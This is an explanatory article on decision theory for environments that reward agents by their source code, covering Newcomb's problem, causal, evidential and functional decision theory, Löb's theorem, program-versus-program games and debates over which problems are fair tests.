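# Environments that reward or punish agents based on their source code

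## Decision problems, agents as programs, and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. A decision problem specifies the agent's options and their payoffs. In most textbook problems, the payoff depends only on the agent's choice and the state of the world. In others, it depends on the agent itself, through either a predictor's expectation of what the agent will do or the source code of the program that makes the agent's choices. Philosophers have argued about the predictor problems since 1969. Game theorists and computer scientists came to the subject later, through games between programs that can read each other's code.

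*Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a short encyclopedia entry, describes two offers and counts only the first as "fair". The first pays $10 to anyone who picks option X and nothing to anyone who picks Y. The second pays $10 to an agent that picks X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing to an agent that picks X for any other reason, such as wanting the $10.

The second offer is a strange test of good choosing. It pays $10 to someone who settles every question by alphabetical order, but nothing to someone who studies the options, works out that X is the one with money attached and takes it, even though that person has done everything a good chooser could do. Anyone can write a similar offer for any rule, such as one that pays only those who choose by reverse alphabetical order, so an agent's success on one of these offers is no evidence of whether its rule is good.

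A grimmer version appears in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can monitor thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between the boxes by alphabetical order. Taking box A in order to save her does not work, because that choice is made for its consequences. A human probably could not save her. An agent with access to its own source code could, by adding an exception for that one choice so that for an hour it alphabetises without weighing anything. Yudkowsky thinks the agent would be right to make the edit, but that this does not discredit the original rule of weighing consequences, since the superintelligence is prejudiced in favour of one algorithm. An agent who weighs consequences can still do well on problems designed for alphabetisers, he argues, provided that the same decision earns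 the same payoff whatever algorithm produced it. The agent calculates that the alphabetically first option pays best, and takes it. This works for the $10 offer for picking X, but not for the offer for alphabetising.

### Program, policy and act

An agent's *program* is the text of the algorithm that produces its choices. Its *policy* maps each possible observation to what it would then do. Its *act* is what it does on a given occasion.

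Suppose a lamp shows red or green and the agent presses a left or a right button. Under a red lamp the left button pays $10; under a green lamp the right button does. Here are three programs for the job, in the language Python:

```
def table(light):
    return {"red": "left", "green": "right"}[light]

def calculator(light):
    pay = {"red":   {"left": 10, "right": 0},
           "green": {"left": 0,  "right": 10}}
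    return max(pay[light], key=pay[light].get)

def stubborn(light):
    return "right"
```

The first program looks the answer up. The second compares the two payoffs and returns the button with the larger one. The programs share little text but have the same policy, which is to press left on a red day and right on a green day. The program `stubborn` has a different policy, although all three perform the same act on a green day.

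An environment that rewards agents based only on the button they press must treat all three agents the same when the lamp is green. If the reward depends on what the agent would have pressed under a red lamp, the environment can treat `stubborn` differently from the other two. To treat `table` and `calculator` differently, the environment needs access to something beyond the policy, such as the code.

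*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post from which updateless decision theory grew, similarly describes an agent as source code S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Dai then considers a second program, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. What S returns on X therefore determines what S′ returns on X, and so how any larger program containing S or S′ runs, even when no signal passes between S and S′. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is, in effect, a larger program that contains an S′.

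### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known decision problem involving a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before two boxes. There is $1,000 in box A, which is transparent. The other box, B, is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already prepared box B and gone away. She put the million in it if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

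| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both sorts of agent, the average winnings are:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = **$990,000**
- Two-boxers: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = **$11,000**

One-boxers still earn more on average when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. With accuracy *q*, one-boxers average *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxers do better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005. Yet in each column of the table, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one. The dispute arises because both observations are correct.

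Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B, so the probability *p* that B is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the value of *p*.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Given that the agent takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. The expected value of taking both boxes is $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

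Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should choose as if selecting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. The predictor bases its forecast on an accurate model of the same procedure, so an agent who imagines the procedure returning "two boxes" must also imagine that the predictor most likely foresaw this and left B empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one box.

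EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this fictional case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A straightforward follower of EDT refrains because taking up smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. FDT treats the lesion differently from a predictor because a predictor models the agent's decision, while the lesion is present or absent regardless of what the decision procedure returns. Defenders of EDT have versions of the theory that recommend smoking, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, those versions also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

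To weigh its options, an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if its decision procedure returned an output that it does not return. Logic fixes what a deterministic procedure returns on a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 can only be 7336, so the agent is reasoning about a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this, and they call it the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. That seems a little optimistic, because the mathematicians do not yet know that the conjecture is false, whereas an agent simple enough to predict its own output would know which outputs are impossible.

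### How a program can refer to its own code

A program can receive another program's code as ordinary text input. Getting access to its own code seems harder, because if a program had to contain a complete copy of its own text, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

The way out is to store part of the text once and use it twice. An English instruction can do it:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

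Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself on the page. The same trick works in Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template. The second half prints the template, replacing the marker `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output matches the line of code character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

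A program that reconstructs its own source code can compare it with another program's, analyse it, or pass it on instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that this is possible in any general-purpose programming language. FDT relies on it too, because an FDT agent's model of the world has to include a variable for the output of its own procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for its own output without yet knowing the variable's value.

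### Simulating a program and proving something about it

Someone with a program's source code can find out what it will do on a given input by simulating it, which means running the code on that input. If the agent in Newcomb's problem is a deterministic program, the predictor can run a copy of it on a description of the two boxes, fill box B according to the output, and never be wrong. Simulation shows only what the program does on that one input, and it works only if the program finishes.

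Simulation can fail to finish when both programs try it. If program A begins by simulating B, and B begins by simulating A, the simulations nest forever and neither program returns anything. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an introduction to games between programs, bars its players from running each other's code for this reason. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, concentrate on programs that use proofs because naive mutual simulation can recurse forever. A less naive program can break the loop by sometimes acting without simulating anyone.

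The alternative is to prove something about the program from its text, without running it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes how this works. Its agents are short Python functions that take an opponent's source code and return C (cooperate) or D (defect). They play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. To try to prove a fact about its opponent, an agent goes through strings of characters in alphabetical order, up to a fixed length, and runs a proof checker on each one. The search succeeds if the checker accepts a string as a valid proof of the fact.

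A proof search with a length limit can fail even when the statement is true. DefectBot, for example, is a program that ignores its input and returns D. A human reader can easily see that it will defect, but as Critch and colleagues point out, a search limited to ten characters will not find a proof, because no proof is that short. A limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, is ample. If a search does find a proof, and the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), then the program behaves as the proof states. One proof can also cover every possible input, which no single simulation can do.

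The two methods are more similar than they seem. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a completed simulation amounts to a proof of what the program does on that input, since each step of the run can be checked. Neither method always works. By Rice's theorem, a 1951 result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can take an arbitrary program's text and always determine a nontrivial fact about its behaviour, so no universal test exists even for whether two programs have the same policy. The programs `table` and `calculator` are easy to compare only because they are tiny.

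### The provability operator and Löb's theorem

Proofs about programs need a formal system, and the usual one is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs as claims about numbers, because one can encode any text, including a program or a proof, as a number.

Logicians write □p, read "box p", for the sentence of arithmetic which states that p has a proof in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes this from PA ⊢ p, a mathematician's assertion from outside the system that such a proof exists. □p is a sentence of PA, so it can appear as a line in a PA proof.

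One would expect PA to be able to prove □p → p ("if p is provable, then p") for any sentence p, since that looks like the least a system could do to endorse its own proofs. It generally cannot. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

> **Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

If PA can prove that the provability of p would imply p, then PA can prove p. Intuitively, PA can prove that it is reliable about a sentence only when it can prove the sentence itself. Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If p is a contradiction, □p → p means that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove the contradiction.

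Suppose a program reconstructs its own source code and then searches through all PA proofs, without a length limit, for a proof that it returns C. If it finds one, it returns C. This program does return C, although it might seem that it would search forever, because it is waiting for a proof about the result of its own search. Let p be the sentence "this program returns C". PA can verify from the code that if a proof of p exists, the search will reach it and the program will return C, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so the program eventually finds a proof.

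*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to pairs of programs that read each other. It describes the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem, because in both, one party's action depends on what it can work out about the other's choice.

### Setting a test, judging one, and writing code that others will read

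Someone who sets a test has to state exactly what the environment reads about the agent. In a footnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick specified that a predictor who expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin leaves box B empty. Yudkowsky points out that an agent who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than one who reasons her way to the same choice, so the payoff in the original Newcomb's problem depends on how the agent chooses as well as on what she chooses.

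The average one-boxer wins $979,000 more than the average two-boxer. Anyone who judges a test by such a difference has to decide whether it reflects badly on the losing theory or only on the predictor, and causal decision theorists and their critics still disagree about this.

Someone who writes a program for others to read has to think about the text as well as the policy. Arbital describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. Adding a comment to one of two CliqueBots makes them defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on how the code runs.

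## Stating what the environment can read about the agent

A description of Newcomb's problem in ordinary English doesn't specify the predictor's method. Two readers can agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether the predictor looks at the agent's choice, its habits in other situations or its source code. Writing the problem as a program removes this ambiguity, because the code has to include the step that gets information about the agent, and readers can find it there.

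### A universe program with a slot

The *universe program* represents the whole situation, including the boxes and the predictor. It calls the agent program as a subroutine and returns the agent's winnings. A decision problem is a universe program with the agent program left undefined, and each choice of agent program determines a payoff.

Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem this way in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). In his program, `A` stands for the agent, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The comments here mark the two places where the universe calls it:

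```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    # call to the agent: the prediction
    box2 = 1000000 if (A() == 1) else 0
    # call to the agent: the choice itself
    return box2 if (A() == 1) else (box1 + box2)
```

The environment can implement a perfect predictor by calling the agent one extra time. An agent that always returns 1 wins $1,000,000, and an agent that always returns 2 wins $1,000. The other two amounts in the usual payoff table, $1,001,000 and nothing, would require the two calls to return different answers, but a deterministic program with no input always returns the same answer.

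Anyone can prove "if A returns 1, U returns 1,000,000" and "if A returns 2, U returns 1,000" from the text of `U`, without reading `A`. Slepnev builds an agent that relies on such proofs. It uses an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof to look for a provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest payoff.

The agent might find a proof that it will not take one box. It could then also prove "if A returns 1, U returns 42", because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. It might then reject one-boxing based on this worthless proof. To prevent this, the agent first checks whether the proof system can show that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof. This eliminates the worthless proofs, and the agent takes one box.

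In this setting, a decision theory is an agent program with a slot for the universe's source code. The universe can run the agent, but if the agent also ran the universe, neither would ever finish. The agent therefore reasons about the universe's source code as text instead of running it.

To find out what an environment reads, go through the universe program and stop at every mention of the agent. Note the input on which the universe calls the agent, and whether the call stands for the agent's real choice or somebody's forecast of it. Check whether the universe does anything with the agent's text other than run it. Then imagine swapping `A` for a different program with the same outputs. If the payoff could change, the problem is code-dependent. In Slepnev's universe it could not. (The definition of an extensional problem turns this swap into a formula of provability logic.)

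### Acts, decisions, policies and code

The simplest universe calls the agent once and pays according to the answer. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* when the payoff depends only on acts that the agent has already performed, as in the offer of $10 for picking X. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor decides what goes into the opaque box before the agent acts. It is *decision-determined*, Yudkowsky's term for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does, or would do, at the choices it faces in the problem. The payoff can depend on a forecast of those choices, as long as nothing else about the agent affects the forecast. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined.

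The words "would do" matter when both boxes are transparent. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes finds the second one empty, so it loses the million because of a choice it never gets to make.

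Counterfactual mugging, an example in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, goes further. A coin lands heads or tails. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Dai's program, slightly shortened and with the agent as `S`, looks like this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
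        balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "give":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

If the prediction is accurate, an agent that gives gets nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. On tails, the payoff depends on what the agent would do with an input it never receives. Whether this still counts as decision-determined depends on whether the heads branch is part of the same problem, which depends partly on how much the author includes in the problem description. An environment in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) depends more clearly on the whole policy, because it rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero.

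Another notation cannot express dependence on the agent's source code. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a problem using a *dependence function* F. F takes the agent's policy π₀, which here is a probability for each action, and returns a policy π_j = F_j(π₀) for each part of the environment that depends on the agent, such as a predictor. If two agents have different code but the same action probabilities, F returns the same policies for both.

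Dai's program doesn't guarantee that the payoff depends only on the agent's policy, because it passes `S` itself to the function `predict`. The payoff depends on the policy if `predict` only runs `S` on the input "heads", but it depends on the code if `predict` bases its answer on whether the text of `S` contains a particular comment. The call to `predict` is the same in both cases, so a reader has to read the function itself to tell which applies.

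### Why the record of payoffs is not enough

Yudkowsky requires that the payoff mechanism not depend on the agent's algorithm. Someone without the universe program might instead try to classify a problem from its history, by checking whether agents who made the same choice received the same payoff, but this is a weaker test. Yudkowsky explains the difference using two vaccines and two genotypes.

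In a version with made-up payoffs, a person's genotype determines how well each vaccine works for them and also inclines them to choose one over the other.

| | Takes vaccine A | Takes vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 (full recovery) | 0 (death) |
| Genotype B | 0 (death) | 5 (slow recovery) |

Suppose that everyone with genotype A has so far chosen vaccine A, and everyone with genotype B has chosen vaccine B. In the record, vaccine A always yields 10 and vaccine B always yields 5. The payoff seems to depend only on the choice, so anyone relying on the record would recommend vaccine A to everyone, which would kill every person with genotype B who followed the advice. The record contains no deaths because the genotype that makes a vaccine deadly also leads people to avoid it.

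The genotype plays the role of the algorithm here. It influences the choice, and it also affects the payoff independently of the choice.

The record can also mislead in the other direction. In Slepnev's universe, followers of CDT get $1,000 and followers of FDT get $1,000,000, so the payoff correlates perfectly with the algorithm. But the payoffs differ only because the agents choose differently. If a follower of CDT took one box because of a reasoning error, and the predictor's copy made the same error, that agent would get $1,000,000. Classifying a problem requires working out what would happen to an agent with a different algorithm that made the same choices, and the record may contain no such agent.

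### Nozick's coin clause

Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original problem is not decision-determined by this standard because, under a footnote, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who consciously randomises their choice, such as by flipping a coin or letting the colour of the next object they see decide.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calls the ban on randomising unmotivated and compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. That seems a little harsh, because one of his own examples suggests a motive. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the result of any individual's randomising. Her best strategy is to predict one box for everyone in the first group and two boxes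 for everyone in the second, which makes her right 80% of the time.

Members of the 0.8 group can work out that their opaque box is full. They get the million every time, plus $1,000 the one time in five they take both boxes. Their average is $1,000,200, which is $200 more than a person who always takes one box gets. Nozick's clause removes this advantage.

Other repairs don't involve the algorithm. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests a predictor who can foresee coin flips, so a person whose coin will land on one-boxing finds the million, just as any other one-boxer does. In a universe program, the author would fix the flip's result in advance and supply it to both calls.

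In a variant by Scott Aaronson, which Neal mentions, the predictor estimates the agent's probability *p* of taking one box and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The agent always takes the opaque box, so its average winnings are *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. EDT recommends *p* = 1 and CDT recommends *p* = 0, so the two theories still disagree. A dependence function that gives the predictor the agent's own probabilities produces the same problem. The predictor can be right as little as half the time, when *p* = ½.

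### Four agents and four mechanisms

Four agents choose between options labelled "one box" and "two boxes". The reasoner works out that one-boxers end up richer and takes one box. The alphabetiser takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary. The coin-flipper takes one box because of how its coin landed. The two-boxer takes both boxes.

They face four mechanisms:

- **Payment by act** waits for the choice, then pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two.
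- **Perfect predictor** fills the opaque box for anyone who will in fact take one box, and foresees coin flips.
- **Nozick's footnote** works like the perfect predictor, except that the opaque box stays empty for anyone who randomises.
- **Alphabetisers only** fills the opaque box for agents who choose by alphabetical order and for nobody else, much like the second offer in *Fair problem class*.

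| | Payment by act | Perfect predictor | Nozick's footnote | Alphabetisers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alphabetiser | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Coin-flipper | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The reasoner, the alphabetiser and the coin-flipper all take one box, so if their payoffs differ within a column, the mechanism must be using something other than the choice. Their payoffs do differ in Nozick's footnote and under the alphabetisers' prize, so both are code-dependent.

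The columns for payment by act and the perfect predictor are identical, and no amount of this kind of data would distinguish the two mechanisms. But a follower of CDT would take one box under payment by act and both boxes against the predictor, because the choice causes the million to appear only under payment by act. Equal payoffs for three agents also don't prove that a mechanism ignores code, since one that punished every program containing the word "lamp" could produce the same column.

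One objection to the verdict on Nozick's footnote is that the coin-flipper would have taken both boxes if the coin had landed the other way. Its policy therefore differs from the reasoner's if the coin counts as an input, and a mechanism could respond to that difference without looking at anyone's code. Neal describes a way of randomising that avoids this objection, which is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. The result is as good as random to you until you do the sum, but if the total is even, you will take one box every time, just as the reasoner does. On a literal reading of the footnote, the opaque box is still empty for this person, and the only remaining difference from the reasoner that could explain this is the method of choosing.

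### Causal graphs with a node for the decision rule

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. A graph with only one node for the agent cannot show whether the predictor responds to the agent's choice or to something that causes that choice. MacDermott and colleagues give each variable a second node for its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

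In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences the decision and, through the predictor's mechanism, the prediction. The decision and the prediction both influence the payoff. A CDT agent imagines setting the decision node from outside, which cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes looks better. In their account of FDT, the agent imagines setting the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

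They also draw a node for source code, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with the same program. With that node added, and the predictor's mechanism left out for brevity, the kinds of problem look like this:

```
Action-determined:     code → rule → act → payoff

Decision-determined:   code → rule → act → payoff
                              rule → prediction → payoff

Code-dependent:        code → rule → act → payoff
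                       code → payoff
```

In a code-dependent problem, some path runs from the code to the payoff without passing through the decision rule. The alphabetisers' prize has one.

The graphs also expose problems that make no sense as stated. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing will prove her wrong whatever she predicts. The act and the prediction would have to influence each other, and causal graphs do not allow such loops. A programmer would run into the same trouble, because the universe has to call the agent to determine whether to fill the box, but the agent's input includes whether the box is full. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend that predictions depend on the decision rule, so that the universe can compute what the agent would do on seeing a full box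 before the box is filled or left empty.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, comes to similar distinctions from statistics. His graphs include a node for the agent's decision theory. One of his assumptions, U(*a*, *d*) = U(*a*), is that the theory *d* affects the agent's utility only through the act *a*. This corresponds to an action-determined problem. The assumption holds in his version of the smoking lesion problem but fails in Newcomb's problem, where the theory can also affect the prediction.

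For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander makes the weaker assumption that if two theories prescribe the same act for everyone, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing under either. This is close to Yudkowsky's requirement for a decision-determined problem. Sjölander has to assume it because the predictor might find followers of one two-boxing theory harder to predict than followers of another.

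He then asks which theory a policymaker should want everyone to follow. Suppose the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise by Δ if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT, people would gain the $1,000 for certain and lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better when Δ is below 0.001.

The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose she uses only age, sex and education, and these correlate with people's decision theories so well that she is right 99% of the time. Changing someone's decision theory would not change any of these traits, so Δ is zero and CDT wins. The payoff depends on facts such as the person's age, so the problem is not decision-determined, although its record could look exactly like that of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads decisions.

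### Cases that are hard to classify

Real predictors make mistakes, and they probably make more about some programs than about others. If a predictor is right about 99% of reasoners and 90% of alphabetisers, a reasoner who takes one box averages $990,000 and an alphabetiser who does the same averages $900,000. Strictly speaking, this difference makes the problem code-dependent. Almost every realistic version of Newcomb's problem is code-dependent by that standard, and the definitions don't specify how large a difference to tolerate.

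The slot is an idealisation. Slepnev's universe calls `A` twice by name, but a predictor's model of an agent would be a separate piece of the world, perhaps written quite differently. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the difficulty as having several roughly agent-shaped pieces in the same world. In the discussion under his post, Slepnev notes that the agent has to find its own copies without being told where they are. It also has to prove that they are equivalent to itself, and by Rice's theorem no general method for that exists. An author who writes `A()` in two places has already done this work for the agent.

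Some predictors respond to attitudes. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if she expects the agent to sincerely endorse one-boxing, whatever it goes on to do. An agent that endorses one-boxing but misreads the instructions and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, while an agent that takes one box but thinks doing so is foolish gets nothing. If we consider only choices in the problem, the payoff is code-dependent, since two one-boxers can receive different amounts. But endorsement also shows up in other behaviour, such as what the agent would say if asked. If endorsing means answering yes to a question, the universe can call the agent on that question, and the payoff depends only on the policy. Sincere endorsement is harder to capture this way, because a careful liar gives the same answer as a believer, and it is not obvious that the two must behave differently in any other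 situation.

Allowing payoffs to depend on behaviour outside the problem sometimes seems reasonable, but it also creates problems. A program in a Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate only with opponents who would cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, so that it can exploit opponents who cooperate with everyone. But if one program cooperates only with blue-eyed agents, a second might cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with the first. The second program responds only to behaviour, yet it penalises brown-eyed agents for sensibly defecting against the first, which would never have cooperated with them.

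A definition of fairness is circular if it requires any outside situation a program takes into account to be fair too. Ranking programs by complexity and letting each one consider only simpler programs would remove the circularity, but it would also exclude two equally complex programs that reason about each other.

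## Judging whether a problem is a fair test of a decision theory

People can agree on every line of a universe program and still disagree about what its payoffs prove. A two-boxer can accept that Newcomb's predictor responds only to decisions and that one-boxers end up far richer, and still think that two-boxing is the rational choice.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for irrational people. Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued in 1978 that the real moral of Newcomb's problem is that a good predictor who pays handsomely for irrationality will make irrational people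 rich.

James Joyce gives the reply to a character called Rachel in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Rachel takes the extra thousand dollars and her friend Irene leaves it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the predictor knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got whatever she did. Rachel admits that she envies Irene's options, but says she would still have taken the extra thousand if she had been given them.

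Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), separates two versions of the argument behind the taunt. For a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the simpler version runs:

1. One-boxing has an expected return of $900,000, and two-boxing has an expected return of $101,000.
2. An option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational choice.

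The "expected return" of an option here is its average payoff given that the agent chooses it, which is what EDT tells agents to maximise. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has already accepted EDT, so the argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her mind.

The better version is an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT.
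2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice here and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice here and CDT does not.

Everyone accepts premise 1. Wells attacks premise 2 with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as before, but yesterday an observer looked at each player and put the million in the opaque box if the player had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is far richer because they had different opportunities, but Blue loses $1,000 every month by taking only one box, while Green has never made a mistake. Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the predictor works from a brain scan and fills the opaque box for people with a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and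 two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because they have E.

How good the comparison with eye colour is depends on what E is. If Blue started taking both boxes, the observer would still fill the opaque one, and Blue would collect $1,001,000 a month. If E would likewise survive a change of mind about boxes, then one-boxers are just lucky, but the problem is no longer decision-determined. If E is instead whatever in the brain produces the decision, it looks much less like eye colour, because a one-boxer who became a two-boxer would lose both E and the million. A causal decision theorist can still reply that by the time she chooses, the scan is over and she can no more control its result than the colour of her eyes.

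### A rival problem in which EDT does worse

Lewis hoped to convince one-boxers that a predictor can impoverish the followers of any theory, including their own, but he found that the obvious example fails. In that example, the predictor announces that she will leave the million if and only if she expects the agent to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Let *a* be the agent's probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box, and *b* the probability given that the agent takes both. The extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so EDT favours one box when *a* > *b* + 0.001 and both boxes when *a* < *b* + 0.001.

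- If *a* < *b* + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational according to EDT, so the predictor rewards it. But then *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0.
- If *a* > *b* + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards that. But then *a* is close to 0 and *b* is close to 1.
- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. But then *a* and *b* are both about 0, with no gap of 0.001 between them.

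This predictor is impossible because every case leads to a contradiction. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends a choice once the agent confidently expects it to have the best outcome. Lewis regretfully concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

Wells gets around this by using the fact that EDT can recommend paying to avoid information. If a follower of EDT looked inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She therefore expects the box to be empty if she looks, and with a 90% reliable predictor she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. She would still end up richer than a follower of CDT, so to turn the taunt against EDT, Wells needs a problem in which the predictor doesn't control the money.

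In his problem, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying gets her nothing extra, so at this point nobody should buy. Wells then adds a light. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy, and sets the light as follows:

- If the box holds the cheque and she forecast "free", the light is on.
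- If the box holds the invoice and she forecast "buy", the light is off.
- Otherwise she tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light at no charge, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, these are the averages that a follower of EDT calculates once she has looked:

| | Buys the box | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
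| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

In the top row, if she buys, the predictor must have forecast it. That forecast would have turned the light off if the box held an invoice, so the box holds the cheque and she nets $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the invoice.

EDT recommends buying no matter what the light shows. A follower of EDT can predict this before she looks, and at that point she thinks buying is a mistake because it loses $2,000 on average. Paying the fee and then taking the box for free loses $1,000 on average, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free no matter what the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Both find the cheque half the time, so a difference in opportunity doesn't explain the EDT follower's loss.

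Wells argues that followers of CDT do better than followers of EDT even though neither group can bind itself in advance. This answers a defense that someone might give of EDT, that its followers lose only because they can't bind themselves to look and then take the box for free.

Ahmed, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described any single problem in which EDT does worse. He finds four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), summarises the main complaint: at the first stage, one agent expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about something that matters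 to the decision and their situations aren't comparable.

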